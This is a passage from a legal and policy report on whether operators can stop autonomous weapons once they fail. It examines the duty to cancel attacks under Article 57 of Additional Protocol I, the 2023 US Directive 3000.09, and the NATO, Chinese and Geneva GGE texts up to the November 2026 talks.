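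Scharre also does not rule out all use of fully autonomous weapons. He thinks a country fighting for survival might logically accept greater risks, and that a drone cut off from its operators might need some limited ability to defend itself. But because failures are bound to happen eventually, he says the military need must be quite high to justify the risk. He doubts that it is high enough for weapons that attack people. Soldiers on foot move far more slowly than missiles, so defenders would lose little by waiting for a human decision.

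### Facts and acceptable risk

Some of this dispute is about facts, and better evidence could narrow it. Heller expects operators to catch few errors and to add some of their own, whereas Scharre expects them to stop many failures after the first wrong attack. Militaries could insert faults into realistic exercises without warning the crews, then measure how often the crews stopped the faulty weapon, how long they took, and how often they stopped one that was working properly. Deveraux's mishap database would help show how often failures occur in service, although attacks that nobody observes may never be recorded in it.

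People could agree on all those figures and still disagree about whether to use the weapon. Deveraux thinks commanders need less certainty about a target when the enemy is overrunning their position than when they plan an attack near civilians, and he says the same is true of artillery. He treats the loss of recall as one of several risks to manage in the plan. Scharre gives more weight to the rare disaster in which many weapons fail together, so he would keep a person able to step in wherever possible, even if that meant losing some speed. A commander may also judge the risk differently from the people living under the drone's flight path, who have no say in the decision.

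The two views are closest on one item in Deveraux's checklist, the length of time a weapon may operate without human contact. For a reusable drone, this limit is the longest a failure can continue before anyone has a chance to stop it. Suppose a fault makes the drone attack one wrong target every two hours. If it carries at least six missiles, a commander who allows 12 hours without contact instead of two accepts up to six wrong attacks instead of one.

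## The legal duty to call off an attack

Commanders who launch a weapon that nobody can recall take a legal risk as well as a military one, because the law of war requires the attacking side to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The rule is in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

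*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) describes an operation that was first suspended and then cancelled. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. NATO suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to inspect the convoy. After learning that it included civilian vehicles as well as military ones, NATO cancelled all further attacks. The Harop also allows an attack to be suspended, because it can resume circling, whereas a munition that can only destroy itself allows only cancellation.

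### Who is bound

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. The treaty therefore does not bind the countries that developed the Patriot, the Phalanx, Iron Dome and the Harpy.

Customary law may still bind states that have not joined Additional Protocol I. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists as a customary rule that attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. The journal article *Command Responsibility* (2021) notes that the United States accepts many of the treaty's provisions as custom or as its own longstanding practice. This does not mean that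 the United States accepts the ICRC's reading of each one.

The rule has two limits that matter for supervised weapons. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions", although Quéguiner thinks customary law goes further. The treaty also defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", and Article 57 protects civilians, so the rule probably would not have covered the British and American aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003.

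### Apparent to whom?

Article 57 makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for checking the target beforehand, but paragraph 2(b) does not say who must call the attack off. Quéguiner reads the paragraph as placing a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who, during an operation, learns something the planners did not know. If a tank driver is about to fire on a bridge and sees civilians sheltering under it, the driver must at least hold fire and ask for confirmation. Some commentators would leave judgments about excessive harm to whoever gave the order, since a driver may not know how much one bridge matters to the wider plan. Quéguiner replies that the rule exists because planners can be wrong and circumstances can change.

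According to a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), the duty falls on people with the authority and practical ability to take precautions. An operator with a working stop control would normally have both.

Suppose a munition's camera picks up a school bus beside the target but the munition sends no pictures back, so only its computer has the information. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law does not require human judgment in targeting. Jensen also argues that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack based on what its own sensors detect as well as what people tell it, so its software could carry out the duty. The ICRC insists that humans must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. If the ICRC is right, it is hard to say that anything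 has become "apparent", because no person knows about the bus.

That reading could reward a military for seeing less. But Quéguiner says commanders must use the most effective means reasonably available to check a target before attacking, though they need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. A unit that switched off a working video link to avoid seeing reasons to call off an attack would have trouble defending that choice legally.

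### Does the weapon need an abort function?

The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons need to let their users monitor events and deactivate the weapon in time, although paragraph 2(b) does not mention design. Where that is impossible, the ICRC wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. Jensen, who disagrees with the ICRC about human judgment, also says that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack. He calls this partly a design requirement and says that states should test for it when they review a new weapon.

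Jensen also accepts that some attacks, such as a shot from a field gun, can't be cancelled after launch, and he doesn't explain why an autonomous weapon should have to meet a higher standard. One possible reason is that circumstances have far more time to change while a munition searches for hours than during a shell's short flight. That would justify requiring an abort function on long-range hunting drones, but hardly on the submunitions that American artillery used in Iraq in 2003, which searched only a small circle.

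A narrower reading is that paragraph 2(b) obliges people to use whatever means they have of stopping an attack. A separate duty, to take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, then determines whether they should have chosen a weapon that is easier to stop. Quéguiner, discussing a similar question about precision weapons, concludes that states need not buy the most precise weapons on the market but must use the ones they own when practically possible. Other lawyers reject even that duty and leave the choice of weapon to the commander, so long as civilian harm is not excessive.

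If Quéguiner's reasoning also applies to overrides, an army that owns both the Harpy and the Harop should normally use the Harop when civilians might be at risk. An army that owns only the Harpy may use it if it can satisfy the other rules. The ICRC similarly says that the duty may require choosing a weapon that people can quickly deactivate over one they can't. It adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse the lack of human intervention if a slower weapon would have been feasible. A slower weapon may not be feasible for a ship's last defence against missiles.

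The narrower reading fits the treaty's wording better, but it gives civilians less protection when the attacker has never bought a weapon with an abort function.

### When the attack begins and ends

If a weapon searches for hours and can strike several times, its whole flight might count as one attack, or each strike might count separately. An attack might begin when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon finds a target. According to SIPRI (2023), nobody disputes that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but how to apply it remains partly unclear or disputed.

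The ICRC treats each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. It reasons that humans have to assess whether the attack is lawful, and activation is the last point at which they are certain to be involved, because the weapon may later find its target without any human decision. It also points to the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

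Treating the whole flight as one attack has a different problem, because a commander could weigh the harm from one bad strike against the combined advantage of many good ones. The ICRC allows this only to a limited extent. When munitions attack several radars in the same air defence network, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to defeating the network, but each strike must still be lawful.

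Even when each strike counts as a separate attack, operators must consider what they learn from one strike about the next. If the first of ten munitions hits a civilian radar because of a software fault, it is too late to call off that attack. But it may now be apparent that the other nine will do the same, in which case the operators would have to stop them.

### Two munitions and a civilian radar

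The Harpy NG, a version of the Israeli radar-hunting munition, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a source that Jensen quotes. Suppose a unit launches two munitions with that endurance at noon to look for enemy radars, and only one of them has an abort function. At three o'clock, a relief organisation reopens an airfield in the search area and switches on its air traffic radar, which the munitions' software can't distinguish from a military one.

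Once an officer in charge of that munition learns about the airfield, the officer has a fairly clear duty to recall the munition or keep it away from the radar. When the attack began matters little here, because the duty to cancel also covers attacks that are planned but not yet under way. If the enemy is jamming the link, the officer should keep trying to send the command and may have to warn the airfield, but does not break the rule simply because the command fails to arrive.

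Nobody can recall the other munition, so the legality of its strike depends on what the commander could have foreseen at noon. In the ICRC's view, the commander must ensure that every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time in the nine hours, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The launch was probably unlawful if the relief organisation had announced its plans, but the same strike on the radar might break no rule if nobody could have known about them.

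An abort function shortens the period that a commander has to predict. If there is a 2 percent chance each hour that a civilian radar will start transmitting in the area, the chance over nine hours is about 17 percent. If operators get new information every half hour and can recall the munition, the chance of a new radar appearing between updates is about 1 percent. No treaty sets a maximum acceptable risk, but the lower risk is easier to defend.

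### How much intervention the law requires

Neither treaties nor customary law specifies how far a person must be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation. McFarland derives a minimum from the duties that people already have. They must have enough information about the attack, and enough ability to change what the weapon does, to meet those duties. Perfect video from a drone that does not respond to commands would not be enough, and neither would a working stop button without a picture of the attack.

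McFarland separates this direct control from the wider control that armed forces exercise through weapon reviews, training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets. When software takes over some of the operator's work, the responsible person's job becomes managing risk by watching for developments that make a violation more likely and responding to them. McFarland notes that a weapon may reduce the need or the opportunity for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely. The minimum control the law requires can therefore be much lower for a predictable weapon in an empty area than for an unpredictable one near a town.

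Runaway failure is one of the risks that McFarland associates particularly with autonomous weapons, but he does not say how much weight it should have. The treaty forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, and "expected" could mean either the average result or the most likely one. The invented weapon in the previous section has a 1 percent chance each month of causing 500 deaths, so its expected harm would be five deaths a month under the first reading and none under the second.

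The ICRC says users must consider any risk of malfunction when judging whether an attack would be indiscriminate, which is a good reason to count even unlikely failures. Under McFarland's approach, an operator's ability to stop a runaway failure early should therefore affect whether using the weapon is lawful.

### When an operator fails to stop the weapon

An operator who sees a weapon attacking civilians, has a working stop control and deliberately does nothing violates the duty to call off the attack and may be committing a crime. Most failures to intervene are less clear-cut. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that a conviction under international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. An operator who was tired, confused or too trusting of the machine might have had none of these.

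Jensen cites the law professor Laura Dickinson, who argues for administrative accountability through inquiries, sanctions and reforms, which may not require proof of criminal intent. In the F/A-18 case, the US Army's board recommended one such sanction, a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine could apply to a commander who tolerated an operator deliberately letting a weapon attack civilians. It fits badly when only the weapon has gone wrong, because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

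In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, a law student, argue that commanders without a way to override an autonomous weapon, or at least turn it off, "cannot be held responsible for an errant system". That goes too far, because it would give commanders a reason to prefer weapons without an off switch. A commander who can't stop a weapon has still decided to launch it and can be held responsible for that decision.

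### When an operator stops a weapon that was right

Suppose an operator stops a gun because it appears to be firing at an airliner, but the target is actually a missile, which then hits a barracks. Article 57 restricts attacks and does not punish excessive caution, so any penalty would normally come from military discipline or national law. According to the Lieber Institute article, the operator should bear no responsibility if the decision was justified in the circumstances, whatever the result, but should be responsible if it was unjustified, and states should have a way to penalise such unjustified decisions.

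The article also warns that people will hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, and penalties could make them more hesitant. Under the earlier formula, if wrongly stopping a weapon would do as much harm as stopping a failing one would prevent, the operator should stop it once failure is more than 50 percent likely. An operator who also fears a penalty for wrongly stopping the weapon, and considers it half as bad as that harm, would wait until failure is more than 60 percent likely. An equal penalty for wrongly failing to stop the weapon would bring the threshold back to 50 percent, but operators may not expect one if investigators readily excuse people who trusted the computer.

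Jensen and Sharp say that Petrov would have been within the law if he had passed on the false missile warning. He took a personal risk by doubting the machine, although trusting the warning would have been legally safer. An inquiry should therefore judge an override by what the operator could see at the time and how long they had to decide.

### When nobody could have stopped it in time

The duty to cancel an attack applies only when cancelling it is possible. If an active protection system on an armoured vehicle fires before the crew can react, the crew has not breached that duty by failing to stop the shot, though people may still blame them.

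The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in a 2019 paper that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447.

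A nominal override makes it more likely that the operator will be blamed, because investigators can always point out that the operator had an override button. Swiss diplomats made a related complaint when states were drafting Article 57 in the 1970s. They said the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" might burden junior personnel with responsibility that belonged to higher ranks. According to the ICRC's commentary, which Jensen quotes, most delegations wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where even junior officers may have to make serious decisions.

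Elish's argument also challenges those who want human control partly so that somebody is accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that control should serve as a fail-safe, support accountability and keep decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. An operator who can't stop the weapon in time is not a fail-safe, so it would be unfair to hold that operator accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this by asking for training and for displays that explain what the machine is doing and why. These would help an operator who has a minute to decide, but not one who has half a second.

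### Commanders and designers

If the operator is not to blame, someone further up may be. Jensen argues that Article 57 covers commanders at every level and the people who develop, produce, review and approve a weapon, which "leaves no accountability gap". He cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who can't see the target through bad weather and relies on the staff who checked the target, including a lawyer, and on the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Responsibility for ordinary air strikes is thus already divided among many people.

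American policy, extracted in Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, also places a duty of care on those who authorise or direct the use of such weapons, as well as those who operate them. It states separately that Defense Department personnel remain responsible for the development and use of AI.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think gaps in responsibility will remain, because each person in the chain could cite their limited role or the weapon's unpredictable behaviour. Their objection is strongest for criminal liability. A programmer who wrote faulty code years before a war did not obviously "plan or decide upon" an attack, and may have had no criminal intent. But responsibility need not be criminal. Quéguiner says that a state that violates the rules on precautions is internationally responsible, and a state may be liable even if no court can convict an individual. An inquiry can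 also force a contractor to correct a design, or lead to the removal of a commander who ignored test results.

Some accidents may be nobody's fault, as when an artillery shell with a hidden defect falls short. A runaway failure is harder to excuse. Its exact cause may be unforeseeable, but a commander who sends out an armed drone for 12 hours with no way to stop it knows that it might fail and that nobody could then intervene.

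## What governments require and what they are negotiating

The law of war obliges people to call off an unlawful attack when they can, but lawyers disagree about whether it obliges anyone to build a weapon that people can stop. Government policies and draft international rules address design more directly. Some require only a way to stop the weapon, while others also require that it work before the weapon does too much harm.

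### What the American directive asks for

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation that wants a treaty to restrict them. The Department of Defense replaced that policy in January 2023 with the current Directive 3000.09. The directive doesn't cover mines, and it binds only the department, not the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

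The Department of Defense requires the controls of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to give trained operators "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating its functions, and to show what state the system is in. In 2023 it added, as an example of good design, controls that clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. According to Hawley, the battalion's command post lacked that information when a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 in 2003.

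A clear procedure is a modest requirement. A console command would qualify even if a software fault could block it, because the procedure doesn't have to work within a set time or bypass the weapon's computer. For a munition with no radio link, the procedure might be to switch it off before launch.

Another provision applies even when no operator is watching. A weapon has to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone that loses its link while following a truck towards the edge of its search area can't get that input, so it has to break off. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons with no limits on time or area. However, the commander chooses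 the limits, and the directive sets no maximum. The provision also doesn't stop a drone from attacking the wrong truck within those limits.

The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "governable". This principle requires the department to keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The wording suits malfunctions well, because it refers to unintended behaviour, but it doesn't specify who must deactivate the system or how quickly. The principle might be met by an operator stopping one drone in flight, or by the department withdrawing the whole type from service a week later. A gun with simple fixed rules, such as the Phalanx, may also fall outside the principle, depending on how broadly the department interprets "AI".

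### Approval instead of supervision

The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a supervisor. Developers who want to build one that no operator can stop need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything other than the target and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways in service. Because reprogramming can't end a failure already under way, it can protect people only on later missions.

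Supervised defensive weapons are mostly exempt from this review if they select only objects, not people, as targets. This exemption is the closest the directive comes to a rule about timing. A gun that its crew couldn't stop before it did unacceptable damage doesn't meet the definition of operator-supervised, so its developers would have to go through the senior review. The directive therefore requires an override that works in time for the exemption, but not for every autonomous weapon.

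Whether the Bullfrog, the robotic turret that the Marines chose in 2026, needs senior review depends on what it can fire at without an operator's approval. If it can fire only after an operator approves the target, it is semi-autonomous and needs no review. It would probably still be exempt if it could also fire at drones by itself to protect its own crewed vehicle, with an operator ready to stop it. It would need the review if it could fire at people by itself. The department's rules don't let a unit avoid the review by changing a setting, because commanders need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories.

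It is hard to tell how well the review works. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. At a briefing that Human Rights Watch staff attended in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. The small number of reviews might mean that the department was building few weapons that needed one or interpreted the exemptions generously.

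The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 wording, the reviewing officials apparently had to request a waiver together. Scharre notes that the 2023 text replaces "and" with "or", so in theory any one of them can request it. The old waiver also could not set aside the legal review of a weapon. The new waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate part of the directive still requires legal reviews. The waiver doesn't cover that part, or the rules on deactivation procedures and on ending an engagement. A weapon that enters service under a waiver must still meet those rules, but the three senior officials no longer check that it does.

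### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Static defence of crewed installations, onboard defence of crewed platforms | Also networked weapons sited elsewhere, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | It must not select new targets | No specific rule |
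| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Who can request a waiver | The reviewing officials together | Any one of them |

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 exemption, explains that keeping the weapon in the same place as people gave them physical control over it, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned, although the exemption did not mention switches or power cables. Since 2023, a supervised weapon can be placed miles from the base it defends, or on an uncrewed boat, without senior review. Scharre also points out that, unlike the exemption for defending crewed vehicles, the one for uncrewed vehicles is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

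Suppose an uncrewed boat carries a gun like the Phalanx 20 kilometres from the ship that supervises it, and the gun won't stop firing. A crew setting out from the ship at 30 knots would need about 22 minutes to reach the boat, while the gun would empty its magazine in about 21 seconds. Physical access would still be useful afterwards, to make sure that nobody reloads or restarts the gun before finding the fault, but the override during the failure would depend entirely on the link. (Nobody is on the boat, which is an advantage if the gun hits its own deck.)

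In 2012, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, after losing contact, attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 directive has no equivalent rule, so the explicit requirement to fail safe ended when it took effect.

The change is smaller than it appears for weapons designed to select their own targets. A strike drone with a mode for doing so after losing contact would still need senior review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. Developers could also have sought approval for such a drone under the 2012 directive. The old rule was more useful for preventing drones from selecting targets by accident. A drone that is not intended to select its own targets counts as semi-autonomous, and its designers now have only a general duty to minimise failures, including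 those caused by degraded communications.

Supervised weapons are the bigger concern. The old rule never covered them and had little need to, because the exemption kept them beside their crews. The new directive also exempts them on uncrewed vessels, but it has no specific rule for what they should do when the link fails. A strict reading of its definitions would supply one. Operators must be able to intervene even after a failure, and the directive lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, so a gun on a boat that has lost its only link can meet the standard only by holding its fire. On a looser reading, the operator must be able to intervene only while the link works, which would allow a supervised gun to become fully autonomous whenever an enemy jammed it. Adding one sentence to the directive could settle which reading is right.

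Human Rights Watch also objects to the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that the new phrase is softer, but it is arguably more accurate, since no amount of testing can guarantee that a weapon will work as anticipated. The organisation's stronger complaint is that the department removed the word "control" from several places. In 2012, one aim of the testing was to prevent failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The directive still covers the risk of hijacking elsewhere, as unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". But an operator can have excellent judgment and no control, for example when they understand the situation but their stop command doesn't reach the weapon. A policy that mainly requires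 "appropriate levels of human judgment" addresses that problem less precisely than one that requires control.

### New American measures in 2026

The directive is only department policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would write the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require autonomous weapons to allow human operators to supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets.

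The rule that operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene goes further than the directive. A munition with no antenna would have difficulty complying. But a weapon that allows supervision may still have no supervisor, and the published summary mentions no time limit for an intervention to take effect. Two months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed giving the human at least five seconds to decide. An operator who takes manual control of a fast defensive gun may be unable to aim it at anything, so stopping the gun is usually safer.

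The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, similar to the shared database that Deveraux recommends. Near misses would be especially valuable because they seldom become public. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure that the weapons work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. That would make it harder to test whether operators can stop a failing weapon. The committee text was a draft from one chamber and would not be binding until Congress passed it and the president signed it.

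In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and other robotic weapons across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule dated 30 November. The organisers were to send implementation guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

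None of those milestones concerns supervision or deactivation. The career fields could still matter if they keep operators in the job longer than the Army kept its Patriot crews. The directive's rules for combatant commanders, including the ban on using a weapon outside its exempt category without approval, would presumably apply to the new commander too. But Vincent reports that the command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly, and one operator can give less attention to each weapon as the numbers grow.

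Counter-drone defences are under similar pressure to move quickly. In a memo dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of these defences. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, mentions no change to the rules on supervising or deactivating these weapons. The memo keeps legal reviews, which now go to the department's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

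Even so, the memo could affect how carefully officials check an override. An official who wants another month to test whether a gun's stop control works near an airfield has to record that delay as a risk. Vincent's account mentions no similar requirement to record the risk of fielding a gun that its crew can't stop quickly. Recording the risk of delay is reasonable because drones are already flying over military bases, but recording both risks would give decision-makers a more complete picture.

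### NATO, the Political Declaration and China

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, and its principle of "governability" closely follows the American one. Under this principle, people should be able to take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating a system, when it shows unintended behaviour. The words "such as" make deactivation only one possible response, and the principle sets no time limit for it.

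The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has similar wording. States that endorse it agree that they should put safeguards in place against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and although more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, China and Russia had not. It is useful in practice because officers from many countries can ask the same question before buying a new weapon, namely whether it can be switched off. However, a supplier could truthfully say yes without disclosing how long the switch takes to work.

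China defines unacceptable autonomous weapons partly by whether people can stop them. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in July 2022, it listed five characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention or control for its whole task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon is one that people can suspend at any time.

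China's proposal is usually read as requiring a weapon to have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, so any real means of terminating it would take it out of that category. Many weapons would fit neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category. Nobody could suspend the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia after launch, so they would not count as acceptable. But they were not obviously indiscriminate by design or able to learn in flight, so they would not clearly count as unacceptable either. China's wording is stricter than NATO's about what an acceptable weapon needs, but its proposed ban would cover very few weapons that anyone is likely to build.

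### The draft rules in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose 1996 protocol set maximum failure rates for self-destructing mines. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, and they gave the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

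The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the wording the group had provisionally agreed on by 18 December 2025. Under this wording, states should make sure that an autonomous weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself.

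Because the draft says "and/or", a state could comply either by giving an operator a stop control or by fitting a self-destruct timer to a munition that nobody can contact. A munition that self-destructs after two hours without finding a target would appear to qualify, even though nobody could stop it from attacking the wrong target during that time. The Red Cross accepts self-destruction only as a fallback, whereas the draft states no preference between the two measures.

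The draft also uses "should", which does not impose an obligation. It contains firmer prohibitions elsewhere, including one on using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. An abort function could help a commander comply by limiting the weapon's effects after launch, but a short flight time or a small search area might be enough without one.

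In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for the return of a deleted passage that had asked states to make a weapon's effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. Those qualities matter for override as well as planning, because an operator who knows what a weapon normally does will notice sooner when it does something else. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a version of the passage was back in the draft by August, in a section on how states should develop and test the weapons.

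The ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgment and control and to add two restrictions. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The second would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. An operator who is watching can call off the attack. If nobody can, the safest course is to choose targets whose status is unlikely to change during the flight, such as tanks.

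That restriction would not prevent mistakes by the weapon's own software, because a limit on what a weapon may attack works as a safeguard only if the weapon can recognise permitted targets. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado was meant to attack only missiles and military aircraft.

### What states agreed in September

The group revised these measures again during its last session, so the text it finally adopted may differ from the December wording. The transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations had little room for agreement. The chair explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He therefore removed a disputed paragraph on manufacture and related issues, which Austria and Brazil regretted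 losing. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward.

The definition in the text depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers built it for. In another United Nations transcript, from the last day of the session, the chair adds that the definition still covers a weapon if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon picks among them. Both points resemble the American directive, which requires developers to consider every mode a weapon has and does not treat a type of tank as a specific target. Under this definition, an air defence system with an automatic mode would count as an autonomous weapon even if its crew normally approved each shot. That is sensible because a crew under attack may switch modes in a moment.

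Before the text was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over every phase of a weapon's use. A state that shares this view could accept the text and still field a weapon that is out of contact for hours. Whether such a weapon could be deactivated "in a timely manner" would depend on how much harm it could do between contacts, which the December draft does not address.

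A later United Nations transcript (2026) records that the group adopted its report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, dates the agreement to Saturday 5 September and calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

### Does the stop have to work in time?

The texts differ most on timing. In the table, "set time" means a number of seconds or some other measurable standard.

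| Text | Must there be a way to stop the weapon? | Must it work in time? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, autonomous weapons in general | Procedures to deactivate it | No set time | Binds the Department of Defense |
| US directive, operator-supervised weapons | Operators must be able to end an engagement | Yes, before "unacceptable" damage, but no set time | Binds the Department of Defense |
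| Senate committee draft | Methods for intervention or termination | None reported | None unless enacted |
| NATO principles | Deactivation as one possible step | No set time | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration | Deactivation as an example of a safeguard | No set time | Political commitment |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | A stop control, a self-acting mechanism, or both | "Timely", but no set time | Undecided |

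No single time limit would suit both a ship's gun and a submarine, which is an advantage of a vague standard. A more precise standard could set the limit according to how fast each weapon can do damage. Suppose a rule required operators to be able to prevent at least three quarters of the harm that a runaway weapon could cause. The crew of the imaginary missile battery, which takes 80 seconds to launch everything it has, would have to stop it within 20 seconds. The crew of a Phalanx that would not stop firing would have about five. A navy whose crews needed 20 seconds could meet the rule by also limiting the length of each burst, or by keeping the gun's firing circuit disconnected until a threat appeared.

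States have accepted numerical standards in this forum before, including the failure rates in the 1996 mine protocol. Reaction times would be harder to verify, since they depend on the crew as well as the machine, and a military might not want its enemies to know them. The failed mines in Kuwait also show that weapons can perform far better on a proving ground than in the field. A timing rule of this sort would not help against single-use drones like those at Zaporizhzhia.

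### Two more years of talks

The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. At the meeting, which ended on 21 November, they gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons. If Russia is right, no new rule on overrides is necessary, and any requirement to include one must come from the existing duty to call off an unlawful attack. The dispute over whether that duty requires an abort function is a good reason to write the requirement down, whether or not the text is binding.

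Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and Israel was among the opponents, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. The meeting's Swiss chair defended the outcome as significant progress, since the consensus rule had prevented anything stronger.

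Two years is a long time given how fast the weapons have been changing. In Ukraine, the range at which one guidance module could take over a drone grew fivefold before the end of summer 2025. Rules that name a particular technology could be out of date by the time the talks end, but a rule about how much harm an operator can prevent would apply equally well to new designs.

Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process outside the convention, where no single country could block an agreement. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines took that route in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached this way might likewise include a strict rule on stopping the weapons but not bind several of their largest producers.
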